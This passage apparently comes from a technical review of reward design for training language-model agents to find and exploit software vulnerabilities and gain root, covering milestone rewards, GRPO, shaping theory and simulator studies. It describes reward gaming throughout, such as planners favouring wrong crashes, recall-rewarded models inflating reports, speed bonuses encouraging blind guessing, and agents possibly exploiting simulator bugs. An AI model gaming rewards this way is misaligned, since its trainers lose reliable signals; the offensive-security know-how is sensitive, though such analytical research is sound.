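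| Milestone | Raw score | After the logarithm | Gain over the previous milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No meaningful progress | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1: Found the vulnerable code | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 2: Built a PoC file | 1.5 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 3: Submitted it | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.34 |
| 4: The server accepted it | 4 | 1.61 | 0.36 |
| 5: The target ran without crashing | 5.5 | 1.87 | 0.26 |
| 6: A wrong crash | 8 | 2.20 | 0.33 |
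| 7: Reproduced the right flaw | 12 | 2.56 | 0.37 |

Suppose none of the eight rollouts in a group reproduces the flaw. Five stop at milestone 4, two at milestone 5, and one causes a wrong crash. Leaving out the length bonus and the penalties, the mean reward is 1.749 and the standard deviation is 0.203, which gives these advantages:

| Rollouts | Furthest milestone | Advantage with a binary reward | Advantage with milestones |
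|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0 | −0.69 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | +0.61 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | +2.21 |

With a binary reward, the planner would learn nothing from the group. The milestones do provide a signal, but they most strongly reinforce the strategy that caused the wrong crash. This may be useful if the crash happened close to the target, for instance in the same part of a file parser, but it is harmful if the strategy was to make the input so large that the program ran out of memory.

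The wrong crash keeps a large advantage even when another rollout succeeds. In a group of eight rollouts where six stop at milestone 4, one causes a wrong crash, and one reproduces the flaw, the success gets an advantage of +2.20 and the wrong crash gets +1.14. A binary reward would give the success +2.65 and the other seven rollouts, including the wrong crash, −0.38.

### How the logarithm changes the incentives

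The last step is worth 4 raw points, more than the entire score for milestone 3, so Du and colleagues describe the schedule as keeping full success dominant. But the planner trains on the logarithm of the score, which makes the last step worth 0.37, less than the 0.51 for going from finding the vulnerable code to building a PoC file.

The comparison with the early steps may matter little in practice, because most rollouts probably get past them. Between milestones 4 and 7, the last step is still the largest. A bigger concern is that a wrong crash earns 67% of the full score on the raw schedule and 86% after the logarithm.

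Suppose one strategy always ends in a wrong crash, while a second either reproduces the right flaw or stops at milestone 4. The second earns a higher average reward only if it succeeds more than 62% of the time. On the raw schedule the threshold would be 50%, and with a binary reward any chance of success would be enough. A planner that maximized this reward could therefore prefer a strategy that never works over one that works on most attempts.

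The short-strategy bonus could also have more influence than its weight suggests. If all eight rollouts reach the same milestone, their rewards differ only by this bonus, apart from any penalties. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns even tiny differences into advantages of normal size, so the planner would learn only to write shorter strategies. Du and colleagues skip groups with uniform rewards, but this prevents the problem only if they ignore the bonus when deciding what counts as uniform.

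### What the milestones contributed

The evaluation results suggest how often the upper milestones would distinguish between failed rollouts. Without a planner, GPT-5.4 mini failed all eight independent attempts on 115 of 200 tasks. Its best result was a wrong crash on 13 of those tasks, milestone 5 on two, and milestone 4 or lower on the other 100.

On 100 of the 115 tasks where a binary reward would have been useless, no attempt got further than having a proof of concept accepted. A milestone reward could have favoured attempts that submitted an acceptable file over those that did not. That may help early in training, but it would teach the agent little about how to trigger the flaw. The training groups may have been more varied, because each strategy started from a different hint.

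The same figures suggest that the binary reward may not have been too sparse. If the training tasks were similar, about 42% of groups would have contained at least one success, or roughly 220 of the 520 groups in one pass. Some of those would have contained only successes, and a binary reward would have wasted more than half of all rollouts. But training on the groups with both successes and failures seems possible, and Du and colleagues did not report trying it.

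Du and colleagues tested the trained planner with three executors on the 200 tasks, allowing up to eight attempts per task. Compared with the untrained planner, it increased full reproductions from 352 to 431 in total across the three executors. Tasks that ended in a wrong crash fell from 62 to 35, so the planner had not simply learned to cause wrong crashes. The entire drop came from GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1. With GPT-5.4 mini, the executor used in training, wrong crashes went from 11 to 12.

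The number of tasks that ended at milestone 5 changed more, rising from one with the untrained planner to 74 with the trained planner, while the number that ended at milestone 4 fell from 184 to 57. The planner may have learned to get inputs further into the program, which is progress even without a crash. Or it may have learned to collect the extra reward for milestone 5 without getting closer to the flaw. The counts alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

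Training raised the pass rate with GPT-5.4 mini from 45% to 60%, but this gain combines the effects of supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and the milestone reward. Du and colleagues did not compare the milestones with a binary reward, so their results do not show how much partial credit helped.

### Composite rewards for detecting flaws

Better evidence comes from an easier task, deciding whether a given function contains a vulnerability. *Graph Is the Verifier* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to do this by querying a graph of the program. The graph records which functions call each other and how data moves between them, and numbers every element. The model, VulAgentRL, must give a verdict, name the type of weakness and cite the numbers of the elements that support its answer.

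The reward is a weighted sum of three parts:

$$R=0.6\,R_{\text{verdict}}+0.2\,R_{\text{evidence}}+0.2\,R_{\text{type}}$$

The verdict part is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. The evidence part measures the overlap between the elements the model cites and those a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, cited when it investigated the same function. The type part gives half credit for a closely related type of weakness. It counts only when the model correctly identifies the function as vulnerable, so a wrong verdict can earn at most 0.2. Partial credit is therefore a much smaller share of the maximum than in Mastermind, where a wrong crash earns 86%.

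Li and colleagues added the parts one at a time. Their main measure is the share of function pairs for which the model correctly labels both the vulnerable and patched versions. Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right.

| Training | Both versions correct | Accuracy on single functions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.4% | 54.5% |
| Plus a reward for the verdict | 27.7% | 56.7% |
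| Plus a reward for the type | 28.9% | 58.6% |
| Plus a reward for the evidence | 37.8% | 63.3% |

When rewarded only for its verdict, the model did little better than guessing on pairs. It labelled both versions vulnerable in 31.7% of pairs, compared with 19.0% under the full reward. Li and colleagues explain that a correct guess receives the same reward as a correct verdict based on evidence, so the reward does little to encourage investigation.

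This is a direct comparison of partial credit with an outcome-only reward, but the evidence is limited. Li and colleagues report no repeated training runs, and the test set probably has only about 110 pairs, so the gain of ten percentage points comes to about 11 pairs. Their model's lead over Claude Opus 4.7 was about as large, and was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.041). The evidence reward also gives the model new information about which parts of the program a stronger model identified as important. Some of the gain may come from that information rather than from splitting up the reward.

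The result is also hard to apply to exploits because a model can guess a yes-or-no verdict and be right half the time, but it can't guess a working exploit. Correct verdicts are therefore common but uninformative, and rewarding evidence helps to separate good reasoning from luck. An exploit agent that never succeeds first needs a reward that scores some failures higher than others.

### Rewards that encourage more reports

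*Antares* trains models to find the files that contain a vulnerability. Its reward combines the accuracy of the submitted file list with credit for exploring the repository, using the tools correctly and submitting an answer. It also penalizes invalid file names. Early in training, the smaller parts of the reward help the model learn to complete the task. Once most rollouts submit valid answers, accuracy becomes the main difference between them.

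The benchmark results are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of submitted files that are vulnerable) with recall (the share of vulnerable files the model submitted). Reinforcement learning improved F1 at all three model sizes, but it changed the models' behaviour in different ways.

| Model size | F1 before and after | Precision before and after | Recall before and after | Files submitted per task before and after |
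|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 0.108 → 0.135 | 0.149 → 0.136 | 0.101 → 0.178 | 1.30 → 4.23 |
| 1 billion | 0.188 → 0.209 | 0.263 → 0.262 | 0.179 → 0.224 | 1.55 → 2.95 |
| 3 billion | 0.198 → 0.223 | 0.240 → 0.303 | 0.228 → 0.221 | 2.68 → 1.84 |

The smallest model learned to submit more than three times as many files, and its precision fell. Submitting more files is sensible under partial credit when a model is unsure. Suppose one of four files is vulnerable and the model can't tell which. Submitting one file gives an expected F1 of 0.25, while submitting all four gives 0.4. The largest model could check its candidates more carefully, so it gained more by submitting fewer.

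Every repository in the training set contained a vulnerability, so the model never had to learn when to report nothing. The benchmark includes a test on patched code, where the right answer is that no vulnerability remains, but *Antares* does not report results for it. *Antares* also does not compare its reward with a simpler one, so it is unclear how much the extra parts helped.

The incentive to report more is stronger when a reward measures only recall and ignores false alarms, because an extra report can raise the score but never lower it. *Training State of the Art Vulnerability Discovery Agents through Reinforcement Learning* describes dfs-mini1, a model that the security company depthfirst trained to find flaws in smart contracts. Its reward was based on the share of known vulnerabilities it detected.

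As training continued, dfs-mini1 reported more and more vulnerabilities per task. depthfirst says that in its own tests the model beat leading general models on EVMbench's detection task when each had eight attempts, at a tenth to a thirtieth of the total cost. But that task also measures only recall and combines the findings from all eight attempts, so it favours a model that reports a lot. The company acknowledges that focusing on recall produces more false positives, which someone has to filter out later. It proposes training the agent to prove each finding with a working exploit, which would reduce false positives but bring back the sparse reward that partial credit was meant to avoid.

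## Shaped rewards: theory and controlled comparisons

Reward shaping means adding rewards to the true one so that an agent learns faster. These can include partial credit for milestones and bonuses for speed or novelty. The agent may learn to collect the added rewards instead of doing the task. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out a kind of added reward that never changes which strategy is best.

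### Rewards that cancel along a path

Their method gives every state the agent can be in a number, the potential Φ. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′, it receives the true reward plus

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The algorithm multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, which is at most 1, for each step of delay. When γ = 1, delay does not reduce a reward, and the added reward is the change in potential.

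Suppose a trainer sets the potential to 0 at the start, 0.1 once the agent has found the faulty code, 0.3 once it has caused the right crash and 0.6 once it has a working primitive. Reaching the primitive earns 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6. If the agent then breaks its primitive and has only the crash again, it loses 0.3, and rebuilding the primitive earns back the same 0.3, so the cycle adds no net reward. If the trainer instead gave a plain bonus of 0.3 for every primitive, the agent would receive it on each rebuild and could earn more by repeatedly breaking and rebuilding the primitive than by finishing the exploit.

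The cancellation works for any path. Each state along the way contributes its potential twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. Over *T* steps, the additions sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Only the potentials of the first and last states remain in the sum. The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so its actions can't change Φ(*s*₀). The trainer sets the potential of every final state to zero, whether the attempt succeeded or failed. The expected total reward of every strategy then changes by the same amount, −Φ(*s*₀), so the best strategy stays the best. With γ below 1, a loop back to an earlier state can leave a small gain or loss, but the amount subtracted at the end changes to offset it.

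The most useful potential would be the probability of eventual success under the best strategy. The added reward for each action would then be the change in that probability. An action that raised the chance of an exploit from 2% to 10% would earn 0.08 immediately, even if the attempt later failed. But a trainer who could calculate that probability for a browser engine would have little need to train an agent. Any practical potential is therefore a guess. A bad guess can't change which strategy is best, but it can make that strategy slower to find.

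The potential must also depend on the state, which may be hidden from both the agent and the trainer. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, consider it an open question whether anyone can build a suitable potential for defending a network when the agent observes only part of it. Exploit development has the same difficulty, since two crashes may produce identical sanitizer reports even though only one leaves memory in a state the agent can use.

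### Failed rollouts and group comparison

The guarantee depends on taking the credit back when an attempt fails. Otherwise training can favour a strategy that never succeeds, which could happen with Mastermind's milestones. Suppose a full exploit earns 1 in total. One strategy always builds the primitive, stops there and keeps the 0.6 credit. It scores higher than a second strategy that averages 0.5 by completing the exploit half the time and otherwise ending with nothing. Under the 1999 method, the first strategy would lose its 0.6 at the end and finish with zero, while the second would still average 0.5.

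Milestone rewards for language models usually let failed rollouts keep the credit they earned, so these rewards have no such guarantee. They can still be useful when no rollout succeeds, because a model that learns to build primitives may later start to complete exploits. But the trainer is then assuming, without proof, that the milestones lead towards the goal.

Taking the credit back causes a different problem for GRPO. The rollouts in a group all start from the same state, so with γ = 1 a true potential adds the same −Φ(*s*₀) to each rollout's total. The group's mean shifts by that amount too, and the standard deviation doesn't change:

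$$\frac{(R_i-\Phi(s_0))-(\mathrm{mean}(R)-\Phi(s_0))}{\mathrm{std}(R)}=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

For GRPO with one score per rollout, this kind of shaping is safe because it leaves every advantage unchanged. A group whose rollouts all fail still provides no signal, however far some of them got. Discounting doesn't change this, provided the trainer discounts the total in the same way.

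It can help only when the algorithm gives credit to individual steps. Take a failed rollout with the potentials from the earlier example:

| Step | Change in potential | Added reward for this step | Added reward from this step to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the faulty code | 0 → 0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Causes the right crash | 0.1 → 0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Builds a primitive | 0.3 → 0.6 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
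| Runs out of time | 0.6 → 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The single-step rewards identify the three steps that made progress, and an algorithm that scores an action mainly by what happens right after it will reinforce them. For algorithms that score each action by everything that follows, the last column matters. There the potential only shifts each score by an amount that depends on the state the agent was already in, so it works like another baseline and doesn't help the agent choose between actions.

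Shaping therefore helps most early in training and with algorithms that keep a running estimate of how good each state is, such as Q-learning or Proximal Policy Optimization. Once those estimates are accurate, they already contain the information a good potential function would add.

### Simulated attacks on networks

Before language models could write exploits, researchers studied these questions in small simulations of network attacks. The agent in these simulations picks from a fixed list of actions, such as scanning a machine or using a ready-made exploit on it, instead of writing commands. Zennaro and Erdődi (2020) trained Q-learning agents on five such tasks in *Modeling Penetration Testing with Reinforcement Learning Using Capture-the-Flag Challenges*. Agents lost 1 point for each action and usually gained 100 for capturing the flag.

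Their version of Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each action, it updates the entry:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new state and α sets the size of the correction. The 100 points for the flag first raise the estimate for the action that captured it. When the agent next reaches the state from which it captured the flag, the estimate for the action that led there rises too. Over many attempts, the increases spread back to the agent's first actions.

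The penalty of 1 point per action makes the reward frequent but not very informative, since useful and useless actions receive the same penalty. It isn't potential-based, because the total depends on how many steps the agent takes. The penalty is meant to make a fast capture worth more than a slow one.

In the simplest task, a server had 64 ports, or numbered network connections, and the flag was behind a different one in each episode. The agent could scan the server to find the vulnerable port or try the exploit on any port. It took almost 200 episodes to learn the obvious strategy of scanning once and then attacking the port it found. Scanning earned no reward itself, but the agent learned to do it because the resulting observation made the next action far more likely to succeed.

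Zennaro and Erdődi then added a defender to a server with 16 ports. Whenever the agent scanned, the defender detected it with some probability and moved the vulnerable service to another port. When the defender detected every scan, scanning was useless and the agent could only guess. The agent needed more than 16 steps on average because it sometimes scanned anyway, which led the defender to move the flag behind a port the agent had already tried.

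They describe this as the limiting case of a target that reveals only whether an attempt succeeded. Even a cleverly designed reward would not help the agent there, because the target provides no information about what to do next, so the agent can only try every option.

A larger task with four ports, five possible services and four possible input parameters had over 2 million states. The agent stored only the states it encountered, and after a million episodes its table held about 350,000 entries. In a website task, Zennaro and Erdődi had the agent treat all files alike, which cut the table to about 180 entries. After 100,000 training episodes, the agent captured the flag in eight to ten steps.

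Recorded solutions also helped on the larger task. An agent that saw 100 recordings and then trained for 100 episodes did as well as one that trained for almost 2,000 episodes without recordings. With 500 recordings, it matched an agent that had trained for 100,000 episodes. The reward was the same in every case, so the gains came entirely from the information about the task in the recordings.

### Curiosity, hierarchies and reward machines

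A curiosity bonus rewards an agent for reaching situations it has not seen before, which gives it a signal even when it never succeeds. Yang and Liu (2022), in *Behaviour-Diverse Automatic Penetration Testing*, trained simulated attackers with a bonus computed by random network distillation. In this method, a neural network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network trains on the agent's past observations to predict those numbers. Its predictions are poor for unfamiliar observations and improve with repetition, so the size of the error serves as the bonus.

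Yang and Liu combined a curiosity bonus with a record of the agent's past actions, which steers the agent towards newly discovered parts of the network instead of machines it has already searched. They report that the whole system did better than adapted versions of existing algorithms. Their experiments test the whole system, the record of past actions, and a method for producing varied attack strategies, but not the curiosity bonus on its own.

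Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023) tested curiosity on its own, though for a defender, in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*. They started from the agent that had won a public competition in a simulator called CAGE 2. The agent defends a company network of 13 machines against a scripted attacker that moves from machine to machine towards a critical server. They added a bonus based on how badly a neural network predicted the result of the agent's next action.

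The curious agent learned no faster than the original, ended up performing worse, and its results varied more between episodes. Raising the weight of the bonus from the usual 0.01 to 1 in a small follow-up run didn't help. Bates and colleagues think the original agent had probably already found every strategy within its reach, so exploring further would only have wasted time.

This is weak evidence about curiosity in exploit development, where agents have not found every strategy. But novelty bonuses have their own problem there, because a program that places its data at random addresses produces new output on every run, and an agent could collect the bonus by running it repeatedly. The bonus also isn't a potential, because it depends on the agent's whole history. It fades as the agent sees more, which limits the damage, but it also stops guiding the search, much as coverage does once a fuzzer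 has reached most of the easy code.

Hierarchical policies divide the decisions instead. In the usual design, an upper policy picks a subgoal, such as gaining access to a particular machine, and a lower policy earns a reward for achieving it. The lower policy gets feedback after a few steps, and the upper one makes only a few choices per attempt. Yang and Liu describe a 2021 system by Tran and colleagues that divided a long list of attack actions among several smaller agents, which made training more efficient. They also point out that dividing a task well takes a good deal of knowledge about it.

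A reward machine is a small flowchart of a task that tracks which stages the agent has completed and gives a reward when the agent moves to the next one. The same action can therefore earn different rewards at different times. For example, logging in to a server might earn a reward after the agent has found the password, but nothing if the agent is repeating a step. The agent also sees which stage it is in, so it doesn't have to infer this from its history. A trainer can base a potential on these stages, but each move between stages needs a reliable check, and building those checks is the hard part for exploits.

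### Sparse and dense rewards in network defence

Cyber-defence simulators usually have dense rewards, with penalties for every compromised machine and for certain actions. In a 2023 study, Bates and colleagues tested how sensitive training was to the size of these penalties, running each setting 15 times.

Bates and colleagues divided every penalty by ten. This left the best strategy unchanged, since all totals shrank by the same factor, but it didn't guarantee that the learning algorithm would find that strategy. Against an attacker that knew the network's layout, the agent learned more slowly but reached about the same score. Against one that had to explore, its average score after 100 steps was −43.7 on the original scale, compared with −17.0 for the original agent. Multiplying every penalty by ten made little difference against either attacker.

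Replacing the zero reward at uneventful steps with a small positive reward of 0.1 raised the agent's average score against the attacker with prior knowledge from −15.99 to −15.46, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The score against the other attacker hardly changed. A reward of 1 did no better.

In the 2026 study, Bates and colleagues examined whether defenders need dense rewards. They trained agents in Yawning Titan, a simple network simulator, and in MiniCAGE, a faster and corrected version of CAGE 2. They ran each setting 25 times and tested every trained agent for 1,000 episodes. To compare agents trained on different rewards, they counted the machines compromised at each step (fewer is better), including those the defender recovered before the step ended.

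| Reward | Yawning Titan: average | Yawning Titan: worst 5% | MiniCAGE: average | MiniCAGE: worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse: +1 while the network is clean | 2.69 | 2.87 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Sparse: +1 while clean, −1 in the worst case | 2.00 | 2.16 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Sparse: only −1 in the worst case | 10.29 | 10.90 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Dense: −1 per compromised machine | 6.29 | 6.60 | – | – |
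| Dense, with penalties for actions | 6.21 | 6.52 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

The worst case is the loss of every machine in Yawning Titan and the disruption of the critical server in MiniCAGE. The Yawning Titan figures are averages over networks of 2 to 50 machines.

In Yawning Titan, the two rewards for a clean network clearly beat the dense ones. On the 50-machine network with the attacker moving first, all 25 agents trained with either of them found the best possible strategy, and no agent trained on dense rewards did. Dense rewards also made the agents' performance fluctuate far more during training.

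The MiniCAGE results are less favourable to sparse rewards than the average suggests. The gap between 1.29 and 1.41 is small, and in the worst 5% of cases the agents trained on the two best sparse rewards lost about 50% more machines than those trained on the standard dense reward. The critical server was disrupted 0.28 times per episode with the first sparse reward and 2.56 times with the second, compared with 0.03 times with the dense one. By Bates and colleagues' measure, final performance also varied more between training runs with sparse rewards. They suggest that further tuning might fix this, or that putting the server's protection above everything else means losing other machines. A company whose factory depends on that server might reasonably accept those losses.

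Bates and colleagues conclude that a sparse reward works well if it matches the goal and the agent can encounter it "frequently". The reward for a clean network meets the second condition because every episode begins with the network clean or nearly so, and the agent has to learn how to keep it that way. An exploit agent, by contrast, starts far from its reward and may never reach it.

The reward that only penalizes the worst case does not meet the condition. In Yawning Titan with the larger set of actions, agents trained on it received the penalty in fewer than three of every 100 steps on average, and they defended the network worst of all. But this reward also matches the goal poorly, since the agent gets the same reward for losing 49 of 50 machines as for losing none. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the poor performance came from the penalty's rarity.

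Even the reward for a clean network became unreliable when it was hard to earn. On the 50-machine network with a random order of moves, the best of the 25 agents trained with this reward lost fewer than one machine on average, but the average across all 25 agents was 27 machines. This is probably because some agents rarely saw a clean network during training and so had almost nothing to learn from.

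### Why simulator results transfer poorly

These simulators leave out most of what makes exploitation hard. An action such as "use the exploit" stands for work that can take a language model hundreds of turns, so an agent learns when to choose an exploit but not how to write one. Zennaro and Erdődi's agents also have a complete record of what they have found, and their exploits always work against the right target.

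Results can also depend on bugs in the simulation. After the CAGE 2 competition, its organisers fixed two. When Bates and colleagues retrained the winning agent on the corrected version for their 2023 study, its score against the attacker with prior knowledge fell from −13.76 to −15.99. Earlier work had found that curiosity helped against this attacker, but Bates and colleagues suggest that curious agents may have learned to take advantage of the bugs.

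The order of moves also matters. In Yawning Titan, agents trained with a penalty for each compromised machine lost an average of 4.1 machines when the attacker always moved first and 11.8 when the order was random. Real attackers don't take turns, which Bates and colleagues list among the limits of their study. They don't claim that sparse rewards are better in general.

### Speed bonuses for gaining root

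Normann and colleagues compared shaped rewards on real Linux systems, which makes their experiment more relevant to exploitation. They trained PrivEsc-LLM, a 4-billion-parameter model based on Qwen3, to gain root from an ordinary user account. A generator set up each training machine with a weakness from one of ten families, such as a password left in a file or a scheduled script that any user could edit. It varied the names, passwords and file locations, and the test machines used values that never appeared in training.

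During training, the agent had 20 rounds per attempt, where a round is one model response and can include several commands. After imitating recorded solutions, the model gained root within 20 rounds in 76% of attempts on the held-back machines, so success was common before reinforcement learning began. If every task had that success rate, 89% of groups of eight attempts would contain both successes and failures.

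Every version of the reward gave +1 for root and −1 for failure, with a small deduction for invalid tool calls. Normann and colleagues tested two efficiency bonuses, separately and together. One was worth up to 1 point for using fewer rounds. The other was worth up to 0.1 for spending less time generating responses and running commands. Only successful attempts could earn either bonus, so even the slowest success scored higher than any failure.

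They tested each version on the held-back machines every 100 training steps, making 100 attempts each time, and picked the best result. The last column gives the result at the end of training.

| Reward | Best step | Root within 5 rounds | Within 20 rounds | Within 60 rounds | Within 20 rounds at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 200 | 50% | 88% | 90% | 83% |
| With speed bonus | 400 | 80% | 90% | 90% | 75% |
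| With cost bonus | 300 | 67% | 90% | 92% | 87% |
| With both | 200 | 63% | 87% | 87% | 79% |

The outcome reward alone raised success from 76% to 88%, and no bonus added more than two points. With 100 attempts per test, the 95% confidence interval for a score of 88% runs from about 80% to 93%, so the peak scores are statistically indistinguishable. They are also inflated, because each is the best of ten tests. A model with a constant true success rate of 85% would still show a peak of about 90% by chance.

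The same luck could explain some of the later decline. Picking the best test would typically lead to later falls about as large as those from 90% to 87% with the cost bonus and from 88% to 83% with the outcome alone. The fall from 90% to 75% with the speed bonus is too large to explain this way. Success on the training machines stayed high in all four cases. Normann and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were overfitting, or learning habits that worked only on machines like those in training.

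With the speed bonus, an agent often tried familiar exploits in its first round, before it had seen any evidence that they would work. This succeeds on the training machines, where the agent has seen the likely answers before, but less often on machines with new values. The speed bonus also encourages guessing because several guesses in one response count as only one round. The cost bonus shrinks with the time each command takes, so extra guesses reduce it.

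The size of the speed bonus probably also matters. Suppose a careful agent gains root 90% of the time and takes 15 rounds, while a hasty one gains it 75% of the time in five. Their average rewards are 1.03 and 1.06, so training would favour the hasty agent. Ranking every success above every failure doesn't prevent this, because each strategy produces a mixture of both. With the smaller cost bonus, an agent can never raise its average reward by giving up more than about one success in 20.

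The speed bonus also supplies more of the training signal as the model improves. At a success rate of 95%, about two thirds of groups of eight attempts contain no failures. The outcome reward provides no signal in those groups, so they train the model almost entirely to finish sooner. The bonus therefore provides a signal when every attempt succeeds, whereas an agent working on a hard target needs one when every attempt fails.

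The evidence against the speed bonus is only suggestive. At step 1,000, the two versions with the bonus succeeded in 154 of 200 attempts, compared with 170 of 200 for the two without it. Sampling error alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. But each reward apparently had only one training run, and two runs with the same reward could also have ended several percentage points apart.

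None of the four rewards gave partial credit for progress towards root. Normann and colleagues had no reliable way to check such progress, and they did not want to build rules of thumb about privilege escalation into the reward. For example, rewarding the agent for finding files that contain passwords would have taught it to look for them on every machine, even where they are a distraction. They relied on the recorded solutions to teach the individual steps and on the final outcome to teach which steps to use.

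The model trained with the cost bonus was chosen for testing on a separate benchmark of 12 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. It gained root within 20 rounds on 93.3% of attempts, up from 79.2% after imitation alone and 40.8% before any training. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on every attempt, but the small model succeeded more often within five rounds, on 78.3% of attempts compared with 66.7% for Opus.

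All eight of the small model's failures came from one scenario, escaping from a container, which is an isolated environment inside the machine. Normann and colleagues had deliberately left this family of scenarios out of training. In every failed attempt, the agent noticed the access it needed and usually became root inside a container, but it never became root on the machine itself. Gemma 4 31B, a larger model without the special training, solved the scenario in all ten attempts, so the small model may have lacked the background knowledge.

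## Demonstrations, easier tasks and hints

A trainer can keep a verifier that accepts only full success and raise the agent's success rate *p* until successes are common enough to learn from. Researchers have tried having the model imitate recorded solutions before reinforcement learning, adding easier tasks, and revealing part of the solution to hard tasks.

### Training when no attempt succeeds

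Reinforcement learning can't directly reinforce a sequence of actions that the model never tries, although training on something else may make that sequence more likely.

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), Prakash and Buvanesh tested whether a better algorithm could overcome the absence of rewards. They gave a small language model a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph, with ten branches of ten nodes each, and asked for the path from the centre to a given end point. The model never produced a correct path.

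They tried a plain variant of GRPO and three methods designed for sparse rewards. One scores each reasoning step by comparing how often extra rollouts succeed when started before and after it. Another does the same but has a second model, called a prover, complete the attempts. The third changes the objective so that one success among several attempts is enough, which encourages variety. All four ended with a success rate of zero. All four worked on a smaller graph with three branches of three nodes, where the model initially succeeded about 20% of the time.

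The step scores fail because they still depend on a final success. If no attempt succeeds from any intermediate point, every step scores zero. Prakash and Buvanesh then used provers that could solve the large graph about 65% and 85% of the time. About half the steps, or slightly more, received non-zero scores, but the model still failed, and its answers often turned into repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too different from the model whose steps they scored.

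A milestone reward avoids the first of these problems because checking for a crash or a primitive doesn't depend on a later success. Prakash and Buvanesh did not test a milestone reward.

### What a demonstration should contain

Supervised fine-tuning works even at *p* = 0, because the model learns from every token of a recorded solution, whether or not it could have found that solution itself. The quality of the recordings matters a great deal. Normann and colleagues compared six kinds of recordings when they trained PrivEsc-LLM, their small model for gaining root on Linux machines.

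A larger open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, acted as the teacher. In some recordings it saw only what the student would see, and in others it also saw a reference solution, which the researchers later removed from the recording. They also varied how much of the teacher's reasoning they kept. Each version of the student trained on 2,000 recordings, then made 500 attempts to gain root within 20 rounds on machines held back from training.

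| Reasoning kept | Teacher saw the solution | Teacher did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 56.4% |
| Short rewrite | 60.2% | 58.2% |
| Full | 65.2% | 73.2% |

With full reasoning, the student did eight points better when its teacher had not seen the solution. Sampling error alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, although each result appears to come from a single training run. The gaps in the other two rows could be chance. Keeping the full reasoning made a bigger difference than hiding the solution, adding 14 to 17 points over keeping none.

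A teacher that knows the answer can go straight to the right file without the evidence that would lead a student there. It also makes fewer mistakes, so its recordings contain fewer examples of recovering from them. Normann and colleagues explain the result in much the same way. The penalty was clearest with full reasoning, which makes sense because the teacher's search would appear there.

After imitation, the student gained root in 79.2% of attempts on the separate benchmark of 12 scenarios, compared with 99.2% for the teacher. The student solved one scenario in five of ten attempts and another in four of ten, and reinforcement learning raised both to ten out of ten. Training had included the kinds of weakness found in both scenarios, so the student already had some successes to reinforce and many failures to compare them with.

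### Walkthroughs as a first stage

In *Pentest-R1*, Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) found no benefit from supervised fine-tuning. They collected more than 500 expert walkthroughs of practice systems and split them into about 14,000 steps, each with a thought, a command and its output.

Their first stage used the walkthroughs for reinforcement learning. An 8-billion-parameter model read a walkthrough up to some point, proposed several next steps and earned a reward for matching the expert's command, with partial credit for a near match. This reward came after every step but measured similarity to the expert instead of success. In the second stage, the model attempted live capture-the-flag challenges, with eight turns per attempt. It earned 1 for the flag and 0.1 for each command that ran successfully, and lost 0.1 for each one that failed. Eight harmless commands could therefore earn 0.8, nearly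 as much as the flag.

Kong and colleagues tested each model three times per task on two benchmarks and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The table converts their percentages into numbers of tasks.

| Training | AutoPenBench (33 tasks) | Cybench (40 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the walkthroughs | 1 | 3 |
| First stage only | 3 | 5 |
| Second stage only | 3 | 4 |
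| Both stages | 8 | 6 |

On AutoPenBench, each stage alone added two solved tasks, and the two together added seven, three more than the sum of their separate gains. We would expect this if the first stage made successes common enough for the second to reinforce. On Cybench, though, the combined gain equaled the sum of the separate gains, so the evidence that the stages strengthen each other comes from those three extra tasks.

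The failure of supervised fine-tuning is surprising, since the same method nearly doubled PrivEsc-LLM's success rate. The training data may partly explain it. The walkthroughs didn't record the experts' thinking, so Kong and colleagues had another language model invent a plausible thought for each command. Like the teacher that had seen the solution, that model had been given the end point of the reasoning. Published walkthroughs also tend to leave out dead ends. But the same walkthroughs helped when they were used for training with a reward, so their quality can't be the whole explanation.

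### Recordings from real and simulated challenges

A cheaper way to get demonstrations is to record stronger models attempting many tasks and keep only the successful recordings. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with 658 capture-the-flag challenges from 50 competitions. They kept at most two recordings per challenge so that easy challenges would not dominate. Training on the resulting 486 recordings raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score across three benchmarks from 22.0% to 31.9%. The model solved about 32 more of the 323 challenges, and half of those additional solves were on a high-school-level benchmark.

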